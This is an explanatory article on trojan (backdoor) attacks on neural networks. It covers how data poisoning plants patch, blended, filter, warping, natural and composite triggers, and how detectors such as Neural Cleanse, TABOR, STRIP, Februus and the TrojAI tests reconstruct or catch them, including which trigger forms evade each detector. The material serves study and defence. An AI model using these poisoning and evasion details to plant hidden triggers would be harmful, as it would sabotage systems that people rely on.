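# Trojan triggers in neural networks: patches, styles and natural features, and how detectable each is

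## What a trojan is and what forms its trigger can take

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour of a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect. For example, a network that classifies traffic signs may recognise ordinary stop signs but classify any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. An attacker chose both the sticker and the wrong answer, called the target class, in advance.

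The threat exists because few users build their networks from scratch. A neural network computes its output with a very large number of weights, which training sets using labelled examples. Training is expensive, so users rent the computing, take examples from the internet or download a network that somebody else trained. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), ranked these situations by how much the attacker controls. If the attacker supplies only a dataset, the user can search it for anything odd, but a user who receives a finished network has only its weights to examine, or only its outputs if it sits behind a paid interface.

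*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Geigel in 2013. Most later research builds on two 2017 papers, one on traffic signs and one on face recognition.

### Planting a trojan by poisoning

The traffic sign example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added copies of stop sign photographs to the training set, with an image the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled those copies "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network on the mixture. This is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a small share of the training examples or their labels and lets training proceed as usual.

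Training favours rules that fit the labels, and here the network can fit them by combining two rules: recognise signs by shape and lettering, but output "speed limit" whenever the sticker is present. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that recognises signs and one that detects the sticker, with a final step that lets the sticker network's output override the other's. An attacker cannot add parts to an architecture the user has specified, but training can encode both rules in the same weights. In one of their trojaned sign networks, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that responded only when the trigger was in the picture.

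Accuracy on clean test data does not reveal a trojan. Users test a network on held-out examples, which are ordinary photographs without the trigger, so the trojan never activates. A network trained without a trojan averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs. The network with the yellow-square trojan averaged 89.3%, and a version whose trigger was a picture of a flower averaged 90.2%. With the trigger present, the two trojaned networks classified 90.3% and 93.7% of stop signs, respectively, as speed limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a trojaned network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

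The share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output is the attack success rate. Written out for a network f, a target class y_t and an operation T that puts the trigger into an input x with true class y:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_t, given that y ≠ y_t ]

The condition at the end excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Researchers define a successful attack differently. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, because a face recognition system that guards a door would set a similar threshold. Even so, they achieved a success rate above 90% by poisoning about 50 of some 600,000 photographs. Because only about one photograph in 12,000 was poisoned, inspecting a sample of the training data is a weak safeguard.

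*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes labels as well as images, from clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images but keeps their correct labels. Poisoning remains the most common method of inserting a trojan in the research literature. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also describes attackers who edit the weights directly or build a malicious component into the network's design. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid for and tested methods of finding trojans.

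### Adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker finds the alteration by searching for a change that fools an already trained network. A triggered input is similar, but the trojan's maker chooses the change first and then trains the network to respond to it. The maker can therefore pick something inconspicuous, such as a Post-it note, instead of having to use whatever pattern a search returns.

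Gu and colleagues called adversarial examples bugs in networks that nobody has sabotaged. They expected trojans to remain a threat even if researchers fixed those bugs, because recognising a particular property of an input and treating it specially is what neural networks are meant to do.

It is hard to tell a trojan from a weakness nobody planted when you have only the finished network. Reese and colleagues point out that if a small patch sends images of one class to another, the cause may be a trojan or an adversarial pattern, and some adversarial patterns work on many different images, just as a trigger does. A poorly trained network that regularly confuses two classes may also look trojaned. TrojAI had false alarms of this kind throughout. To make trojans easier to distinguish, its test team trained the trial networks to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, but confusions still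 occurred.

Even a network without a trojan has features that work like triggers. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, give the example of deer antlers. Pasting them into any picture may well make such a network classify the picture as a deer. A change that forces a given output is therefore evidence of a trojan, but not proof.

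### The forms of trigger

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a trigger as a function that takes an input and returns an altered version of it. The forms of trigger differ in how this function alters the image.

A patch trigger replaces the pixels in one region, as the yellow sticker does. The region can be very small. The tests in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) include a three-by-three-pixel square in a corner and a single bright pixel in the centre.

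A blended pattern lies faintly over the whole image. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon over photographs of faces. The formula is

img_b = αt + (1 − α)img

where img is the original image, t the pattern, img_b the result, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the pattern. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 250 becomes 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. The person in the photograph stays recognisable, and every pixel has moved a little towards the cartoon.

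The same formula covers patches if α can vary from pixel to pixel, as in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai et al., 2020). This array of α values is called the mask. A mask that is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else produces a patch, while a mask that is 0.2 everywhere produces a blend. Neural Cleanse, an early detector that later work often uses as a baseline, searches for a mask and pattern of this kind and treats an unusually small mask as a sign of a possible trojan.

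The formula does not cover photo filters. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a filter that makes pictures look like vintage photographs, and TrojAI used similar filters, including sepia. These filters have no pattern t to recover, because a pixel's new value depends on its old colour and the change therefore differs from one picture to the next.

Style transfer goes further and redraws the whole image in another style, for instance making a street photograph look like an oil painting. The network's changes depend on what is in the picture, so no simple rule for individual pixels describes the result.

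A warping trigger moves what is already in the image without adding anything. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) applied the same smooth field of small displacements to every picture, so each pixel takes its value from a nearby point. This changes many pixels along the edge of a roof but has almost no effect on plain sky. When asked to pick out the altered images, people mistook 38.6% of the warped ones for genuine, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch.

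A natural object can also be the trigger. Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses that anyone could buy. The glasses set off the trojan when worn by different people and seen from different angles, but a different pair did not. If the trigger is a feature that ordinary pictures already contain, such as a red car, the attacker can plant the trojan by relabelling some of the pictures that show it, without editing any image.

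A composite trigger combines features of two classes. Lin and colleagues trained a face recognition network to output "person C" whenever persons A and B appeared in the same picture, and an object detector to detect a traffic light when somebody held an umbrella overhead. When only one of the two features is present, the network's output is correct. Over seven tasks, the average attack success rate was 76.5%, lower than is usual for patches, and accuracy fell by 0.5%.

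Most of these triggers have counterparts in text. An inserted phrase resembles a patch, and a change in the style of a whole passage resembles a filter. Lin and colleagues put one of their composite trojans in a network that sorts news by topic, and the network labelled a text "business" when it combined sport with world affairs.

### Distinctions that cross each other

Researchers sort triggers by several properties, and a trigger's place on one scale does not settle its place on the others.

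A trigger is localised if it occupies one region of the input and global if it changes the whole input. It is fixed if the same pixels appear every time, and input-specific if a single rule generates different pixels for different inputs. It belongs to input space if it can be described in raw pixels, and to feature space if the common element appears only in the network's internal activations. It is artificial if someone has to add it and natural if ordinary inputs already contain it.

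| Form | Example | Extent | Pixels | Space | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Sticker on a stop sign | Localised | Fixed | Input | Artificial |
| Blended pattern | Faint cartoon over a face | Global | Fixed | Input | Artificial |
| Photo filter | Vintage or sepia look | Global | Input-specific | Feature | Artificial |
| Style transfer | Photograph redrawn as a painting | Global | Input-specific | Feature | Artificial |
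| Warping | Slight, smooth distortion | Global | Input-specific | Feature | Artificial |
| Natural object | A pair of glasses | Usually localised | Input-specific | Feature | Natural |
| Composite | Two people in one picture | Two or more regions | Input-specific | Feature | Natural |

The row for natural objects is the easiest to misread, because a trigger can be localised (confined to one part of the image) without being fixed (looking the same each time). Glasses occupy a small part of a photograph, as a sticker does, but their pixels change with the light, the angle and the face behind them. A search for one small pattern that works on every image relies on both properties. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) deliberately separates them by using visible everyday objects whose appearance varies from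 picture to picture. Natural triggers can also be large. Fu and colleagues, for example, tested the green meadow behind a sheep as a trigger.

A fixed trigger has a set location and appearance, and a network may depend heavily on both. Li and colleagues trained networks with a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the image. When they moved the patch by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Randomly shifting and resizing the poisoned images during training removes much of this sensitivity. A sticker on a real street sign needs some of this tolerance because its size and angle vary between camera images. A physical sticker is therefore somewhat more like the glasses than its row in the table suggests.

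Artificial triggers can be more input-specific than a filter. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which a second network generates a new pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another.

A universal trojan works on inputs of any class, while a source-specific trojan works only on chosen classes. This distinction is independent of the trigger's form, so the table has no column for it. In a source-specific trojan, the sticker makes the network classify stop signs as speed limits but doesn't affect how it classifies warning signs. The attacker does this by also training on warning signs that carry the sticker and keep their correct label. Fu and colleagues note that this weakens the link between trigger and target class, which makes the trojan harder to find. A defender who tries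 a candidate trigger on pictures of every class will see it fail on most of them.

Sources use the word "global" differently. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) uses it for triggers spread over the whole image, while the TrojAI report uses "global trigger" for one that works on every class, however small it is.

Schemes for classifying triggers have changed over time. The 2020 survey by Li and colleagues used paired criteria, including visible or invisible, semantic or non-semantic, and digital or physical. In 2023, Fu and colleagues divided triggers into those in pixel space and those in feature space. A more recent survey by Abbasi and colleagues has four types: patch, blended, semantic and transformation-based. It treats trigger type as one of several axes, including how the trojan gets into the network and how the poisoned examples are labelled. The four types overlap. Eyeglass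 frames appear as both patches and semantic triggers, and low-opacity blending appears under two headings.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) counts physical objects and composites as special cases of semantic trojans, and says semantic trojans have been studied less than other kinds. Much of the evidence on detection therefore concerns patterns that researchers could generate with a few lines of code.

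### Five tasks that share the name of detection

Papers that report "detecting trojans" may be reporting any of five things:

- flagging a model, which means deciding whether a given network contains a trojan at all;
- naming the target class;
- reconstructing a trigger that works, meaning any change to the input that reliably forces the target class;
- reconstructing a trigger that a person can recognise, so that somebody who looks at the result can tell what the attacker used;
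- flagging a triggered input at run time, when a network already in use receives it.

*T-Backdoor* (2026) makes most of these distinctions, with separate entries for the model, the trigger, the target label and the individual sample. It does not distinguish triggers that work from triggers that a person can recognise, though the difference matters in practice. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* is about alternative triggers, which activate a trojan even though the attacker did not plant them. A search can return one of these, such as a meaningless speckle. This shows that something is wrong with the network, but a security guard still would not know which sticker or glasses to look for.

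A method that succeeds at one task may not succeed at the others. Reese and colleagues describe two main families of method in TrojAI. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network on any input. It can flag a model as trojaned, but it doesn't produce a trigger. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input change that forces a given output. It takes far more computing, but when it succeeds, it produces a target class and a candidate trigger as well as a verdict on whether the model is trojaned.

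How well inputs can be flagged at run time also depends on the trigger's form. The method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) needs only the network's outputs. It divides the incoming image into regions, paints over one region at a time with plausible content, and runs the network again. If the output changes, the method treats the region as suspicious and repairs it. In the best case, this lowered the attack success rate to 1.16%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say they assume nothing about the trigger's type, shape or location, and their experiments include blended triggers. But the method skips regions above a certain size, because painting over the main object would change a clean network's output too. A photo filter alters the whole image, so painting over one region leaves the trigger in the rest. Fu and colleagues saw the same difficulty in Februus, an earlier method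 that looks for the part of the image behind a decision and removes it. They found that this part is hard to locate when the trigger is a blended pattern or a filter.

STRIP, another run-time method, is less effective against source-specific trojans, whose triggers work only on certain classes. It overlays other images on the incoming one and checks whether the network's answer stays the same. A universal trigger tends to keep the answer the same whatever is overlaid, which reveals the trojan. This sign is weaker for a source-specific trigger, even if the trigger is the same sticker.

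Composite triggers show how different scanning a network can be from checking its inputs. Lin and colleagues ran two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, which stimulates single neurons, on their trojaned networks, and neither flagged any of the trojans. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being much smaller than the natural features of a class, and ABS relies on the trojan using neurons that ordinary features barely activate. A trigger made of two familiar faces in one picture meets neither condition. Two years later, *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) tested a method called Beatrix on a composite trojan that made a network answer "bird" when a picture combined an airplane and an automobile. Beatrix identified "bird" as the target class and flagged none of the other nine. But Beatrix examines the inputs a network receives, so it had access to pictures containing the trigger, while the scanners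 had only the network and some clean images.

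## A white square in the corner: how a small patch is reconstructed

The simplest trojans respond to a few bright pixels in the corner of an image. Gu and colleagues planted such trojans in networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so a clean digit could not set off the trojan.

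The single-pixel experiments covered all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong answer. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some networks it fell. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time. Another network learned to label each triggered digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4, and did so more than 99% of the time.

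Adapting a trojaned network to a new task does not reliably remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues retrained the last three layers of a trojaned US sign classifier on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those that carried the trigger. When the original network had no trojan, the trigger reduced accuracy far less, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

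A user who suspects a trojan therefore has to look for it in the finished network without knowing what the trigger looks like. In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, showed that a search can often reconstruct the trigger. They re-created the trojans of Gu and colleagues, using a plain white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The square covered about 1% of the image.

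### The search

A single change that makes a clean network classify every traffic sign as a stop sign will usually be large, because it has to override the shape, colour and lettering of all the other signs. In a trojaned network whose target class is "stop", 16 white pixels are enough. For each class, Wang and colleagues measure the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class. They then look for a class that needs a far smaller change than the others.

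The defender needs the network, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power. A candidate trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern Δ (delta), and it turns a clean image x into

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

This is the blending formula again, with the mask setting the pattern's strength at each pixel. A real sticker needs only mask values of 0 and 1, but values in between let a computer adjust the mask in small steps.

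For a suspected target class y_t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(y_t, f(x')) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is small when the network f gives class y_t a high probability. The second is a penalty on size. The mask norm |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the candidate still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

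This minimisation uses the same method as training a network. At each step, the computer works out which way to nudge each number to lower the total. Training adjusts the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the mask and pattern change.

The defender repeats the search for every class, because any of them could be the target. On a face recognition network with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. For the largest networks, a full scan could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by stopping every search early and finishing only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks, plus 100 random classes for comparison. This cut the scan of the face recognition network from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target class.

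### Deciding which mask is too small

The search returns a candidate trigger for every class, including classes that no attacker touched, because some change to the image will always push a network towards a given answer. The evidence for a trojan therefore comes from comparing the candidates across classes.

Wang and colleagues compare them with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Suppose a network has seven classes and the searches return these mask norms:

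15, 70, 80, 90, 95, 100, 110

The median norm is 90. The distances from it are 75, 20, 10, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 14.8. The first class scores 75 / 14.8 = 5.1, while the classes at 70 and 110 both score 1.3.

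A value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The detector flags a class only if its index exceeds 2 and its mask's norm is below the median, because an unusually large mask is not a sign of a trojan.

### What came back

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks, four of which they had poisoned themselves with white squares. The other two came from the researchers who developed Trojan Attack, a method that designs a trigger to strongly excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network to strengthen the link between them. One had a square trigger and the other a watermark of text and a symbol. Both triggers covered 7% of the image.

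All six infected networks had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart was below 2. In four of the six, the detector flagged only the target class. It also flagged one uninfected class in the square Trojan Attack network and 23 in the YouTube Face network, which recognizes 1,283 people. The extra flags do little harm to a user who only wants to know whether to trust the network, but in YouTube Face they leave 24 candidates for the attacker's target.

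The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the planted ones, with success rates above 97.5%. Some resembled the planted triggers much more closely than others.

| Network | Classes | Planted mask norm | Recovered mask norm | Recovered as share of planted | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.81 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.89 |
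| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.12 |

The last column compares the 1% of neurons in a late layer that matter most for the recovered trigger with the 1% that matter most for the planted one. It gives the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so identical groups would score 1.

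In the first four networks, the search put the trigger in the correct corner and gave it roughly the correct shape. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour images many had the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn the exact trigger its maker used, so a slightly different one can work better, and that the size penalty removes any pixel not needed to activate the trojan.

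In the Trojan Attack networks, by contrast, the recovered triggers were about a tenth the size of the planted ones, appeared elsewhere in the image and looked nothing like them. They are early examples of the alternative triggers that *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes.

Because of this mismatch, a repair that disables the recovered trigger may not disable the planted one, so testing only against the recovered trigger can make a network look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tried to disable the trojans by switching off the neurons that the recovered trigger activates. In the traffic sign network, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the success rates of both the recovered and planted triggers to almost zero. In the square Trojan Attack network, the same treatment reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked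 87.3% of the time.

Retraining worked more reliably. The researchers added the recovered trigger to some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each network for one more pass over the data. This lowered the planted trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks.

### Why small, fixed patches are easy

The traffic sign images measure 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels, so a mask norm can range from 0 to 1,024. A 4 × 4 patch has a norm of 16. A pattern blended over the whole image at a strength of 0.2 has a norm of 0.2 × 1,024 = 204.8, nearly 13 times as large, even though a person might hardly notice it. A change that replaces the whole image has a norm of 1,024.

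The planted trigger sets an upper limit on what the search needs to find. If a trigger T sends every image to class t, then the smallest change with that effect cannot be larger than T:

δ(all → t) ≤ |T|

For the patch, the limit is 16, far below what an uninfected class normally requires. For the blended pattern it is 204.8, so the infected class may look like any other. The search can still succeed if the network happens to respond to a small fragment of the pattern, as the Trojan Attack networks did to something much smaller than their watermark or square. But the inequality no longer guarantees a small answer.

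The penalty on the mask also reduces the number of values that matter. A candidate trigger for this image has 4,096 values, of which 1,024 are mask values (one per pixel) and 3,072 are colour values (three per pixel). The pattern has no effect where the mask is 0, so once the penalty has pushed the mask to 0 outside the patch, only 64 values still matter, 16 for the mask and 48 for colour. If the trigger covers the whole image, the penalty makes it harder to recover, because it pushes down mask values that the real trigger needs.

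A fixed patch is also easier to reconstruct because the same mask and pattern work for every image. The corrections that the computer derives from a photograph of a stop sign and from one of a warning sign point towards the same 16 pixels, so they add up. A photo filter changes each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. Later detectors handle filters by searching the network's internal activations instead of the image's pixels.

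A small mask also has to be unusually small for its network to suggest a trigger. Wang and colleagues expect uninfected classes to need larger masks when a network has more classes, because a single change then has to override a greater variety of images. So the same patch could stand out in a network that recognizes 1,283 faces but be ordinary in one that recognizes ten digits.

### Large squares and several trojans at once

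A localised trigger can still be too large to detect this way. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Beyond 14 × 14, or 19% of the image, the anomaly index fell below 2 and the trojan went undetected. The square was still localised and looked the same in every image, but the recovered mask had grown with it until it was no smaller than those of the uninfected classes. The norm of a 14 × 14 square is 196, close to the 204.8 of the faint blended pattern.

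The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face, which fits the expected effect of the number of classes. But these tests used only one shape and one colour, and a white square covering over a third of a face would be easy to notice. Changing the pattern made less difference than changing the size. Squares of random colours, which might have been harder to reconstruct, were still detected on all four datasets.

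An attacker can also plant several trojans with different target classes. If many classes have small masks, none of them is an outlier. On traffic signs the test became unreliable with more than 8 of the 43 classes infected, and on MNIST it worked with at most 3 of 10. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, and an analyst could have recognised the triggers by looking at the pictures. When nine squares in different positions all led to the same class, a single run found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining lowered the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

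For source-specific trojans, whose triggers fail on most classes, Wang and colleagues suggest a separate search for each pair of source and target class. With 43 classes, that means 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. The method succeeded on the one trojaned MNIST network they tried, and they left a fuller test to later work.

### Improving the search and the score

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, by Tao, Shen and colleagues, traces some of the failures to the product of the mask and the pattern, mΔ, in the formula. Where the mask is near 0, changing the pattern has almost no effect on the image, so the search gets little information about which colour would work. If the colour there is also wrong, raising the mask doesn't help, so the search can settle on a poor solution that no small step improves.

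A low norm doesn't guarantee a compact trigger either. A mask with 320 pixels at 0.05 has a norm of 16, the same as a solid 4 × 4 square. Tao and colleagues found many such faint values when they used Neural Cleanse to search a clean network for a change that would make it classify planes as dogs. The resulting change altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the images. Their own method altered 39 pixels and worked on 83%. It drops the mask and gives each pixel two adjustable quantities, one for brightening and one for darkening, with a penalty shaped so that most of them produce no change.

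That network had no planted trojan, yet 39 pixels were enough to make it classify most pictures of one class as another. A better search finds smaller triggers in both trojaned and clean networks, so the result makes detection look harder as well as easier. The detector therefore still has to compare classes.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, kept the mask and restricted what the search may return. They examined the false candidates that Neural Cleanse produced for traffic signs and added a penalty for each fault they saw:

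- **Too large.** A penalty on the mask, and on any colour left in the pattern outside it.
- **Scattered.** The sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A solid 4 × 4 square away from the edge scores 16, and 16 separate pixels score 64.
- **Covering the object.** A loss that is high if the network can no longer recognise an image after the trigger's region has been blanked out.
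- **Larger than the real trigger.** A loss that is high unless the candidate produces the target class alone, with the rest of the image blank. Superfluous pixels around the real trigger do not help with this.

These penalties reflect assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, arguing that a trigger in the middle would hide the object and affect a person's judgement too. This restriction is reasonable for a sticker on a street sign, but it excludes watermarks and anything else that covers the whole picture.

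A year later, Guo, Wang and colleagues simplified the method in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They kept only the size penalty in the search, then used a second search to prune the candidate to the pixels that matter most. They also replaced the mask norm as the measure of suspicion with a score based on how much the pruning removed and how often the candidate works. A real trigger of any size should lose little in pruning and work nearly every time.

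They trained 20 trojaned networks on each of five datasets, varying the size, shape and position of the trigger. The table shows the number of networks in which each method identified the true target class, even if it also flagged other classes. The middle column combines the original search with the new score.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with the new score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
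| MNIST digits | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| LFW faces | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total of 100 | 54 | 82 | 100 |

The score alone accounted for 28 of the 46 networks in the improvement. In those cases, Neural Cleanse had already found a usable candidate but had not flagged it as suspicious.

The figures for Neural Cleanse are much worse than those reported by Wang and colleagues, who detected white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels on traffic signs. The gap may be due partly to the more varied triggers and partly to a rival team running the method. TABOR was tested only on triggers of the kind it assumes. Its perfect record is also weak evidence about false alarms, because the comparison included just one clean network per dataset. TABOR correctly passed all five, while Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged two.

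TABOR reconstructs the trigger more accurately, but still roughly. Guo and colleagues scored the overlap between the recovered and planted masks from 0 to 1, combining the share of the recovered area that is correct with the share of the real area that is recovered. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 on traffic signs and from 0.11 to 0.42 on ImageNet, where the images are larger. Other researchers later tried TABOR on style trojans, which don't fit its assumptions about a trigger's shape and location.

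Trigger inversion is still in use, and Reese and colleagues count it as one of the programme's two main families of method in their final report on TrojAI (2026). They also report false alarms, and the 39 pixels that turned planes into dogs show how these can arise.

### Checking inputs while the network runs

A defender who does not need to reconstruct the trigger can wait for it to appear. Two early methods do this with different assumptions. Neither depends on the trigger being small in the way Neural Cleanse does.

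STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, uses entropy to measure how much the network's answers vary when other images are overlaid on the incoming one. If y_i is the probability that the network gives to class i, the entropy of one answer is

H = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

With ten classes, H is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one class and 3.32 when it assigns equal probability to all ten. STRIP averages H over the overlaid copies. The average is high for a clean digit mixed with other digits and close to 0 for a triggered one. The defender first computes this average for clean images and sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of them fall below it.

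At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with the white square. It missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ten overlaid copies were enough on traffic signs, and checking an image took about 6 milliseconds.

For STRIP to work, the trigger has to survive the overlay and work on images of any class, but it need not be confined to a small area. Gao and colleagues spread a Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image at 70% transparency, and STRIP still separated triggered from clean images without an error. But the margin was narrow. The lowest entropy of a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest entropy of a triggered image was 0.0024.

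The entropy threshold fails to detect source-specific trojans. Gao and colleagues trained a network in which the trigger worked on seven of the ten classes, with a success rate of 98.2%. As a group, triggered images still had different entropies from clean ones, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use this difference, and the paper assumes the defender has none.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) cleans every incoming image without first testing whether it is suspicious. It computes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the network's prediction and cuts out the hottest one. A second network, trained on unlabelled clean images, fills the hole with plausible content. The original network then classifies the repaired image.

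The defence by Doan and colleagues assumes that the trigger occupies a region of the image and dominates the model's decision. They tested it against stickers on signs, a flag on a shirt and a tattoo on a face. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.25% or less on all four datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 96.8% to 95.1% on German traffic signs.

Large patches impair the repair much more than the removal. With a sticker over 25% of the sign, the attack succeeded 1.93% of the time, but the network recognised only 80.6% of the repaired signs. Accuracy began to fall once the sticker covered more than 14% of the sign. Doan and colleagues present 25% as an advance on Neural Cleanse, whose limit they give as 6.25%, but in experiments by Wang and colleagues that limit was 18% or more.

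Februus also copes better with source-specific trojans than STRIP does. Its heat map can locate a trigger that dominates the network's decision on the current image, even if the trigger wouldn't work on other classes. In a face recognition network where the trigger affected 50 of 170 people, Februus lowered the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, so about one attempt in seven still succeeded.

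An attacker who knows about the heat map can train the network to keep the trigger's region from standing out on it. Doan and colleagues tried this on Belgian traffic signs. When they made this training strong enough to evade Februus, the trigger worked less often, the network became less accurate, and its average confidence in its answers dropped below 20%, which a user would probably notice.

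## Polygons and photo filters in the US government's TrojAI tests

Most researchers who publish a detector also train the trojaned networks they test it on, so they know what it has to find. TrojAI gave these two jobs to different teams. IARPA presented the programme to possible participants in February 2019, called for proposals in May and began work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the work to removing trojans as well as finding them, and the final report by Reese and colleagues followed in January 2026.

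IARPA's official *TrojAI* page lists ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International as the main contractors. They worked with university groups, including Purdue and Indiana. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Over the programme, the test team trained 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned.

In each round, the teams received a public set of clean and trojaned networks to develop a detector. They then uploaded the detector to NIST, which ran it offline on networks the teams had never seen. Keeping the test networks secret stopped people from solving the problem by hand. IARPA wanted software that could screen a network from an outside supplier without expert supervision.

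For every network, the detector returned a probability that it contained a trojan. NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that, 0.345. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since −ln p is 4.6 when p is 0.01. NIST later made AUC its main measure because it wanted to reward detectors more for telling trojaned networks from clean ones than for giving well-calibrated probabilities. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random trojaned network above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

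### How NIST built the triggers

The early image trojans used a street scene with a traffic sign pasted onto it and a coloured polygon either on the sign or in the background. The polygon is a patch trigger like the white square, but a detector could not rely on its shape, colour or position. According to *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), its colour was a random value from 0 to 255 in each of the red, green and blue channels, which allows nearly 17 million colours.

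NIST also made some triggers work only under certain conditions:

- **Class.** The trojan is source-specific, so the polygon works on only one class of sign.
- **Position.** The polygon works only in a particular place, such as the bottom left of the sign.
- **Colour.** A red polygon works, and the same polygon in another colour does not.

The test team taught networks these conditions with correctly labelled counterexamples, as for any source-specific trojan. A search for the trigger relies on the network responding to inexact copies of it, and each condition rules out some of those copies. For example, Neural Cleanse often recovered a white square trigger with roughly the right shape but the wrong colours, and a copy with the wrong colours is less likely to work on a network that responds only to red.

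One network could contain up to four triggers. For example, a red polygon might make the network label class 2 images as class 3, while a blue one made it label them as class 4. The test team set the limit at four because more triggers would have raised the risk of ordinary misclassifications that look like trojans.

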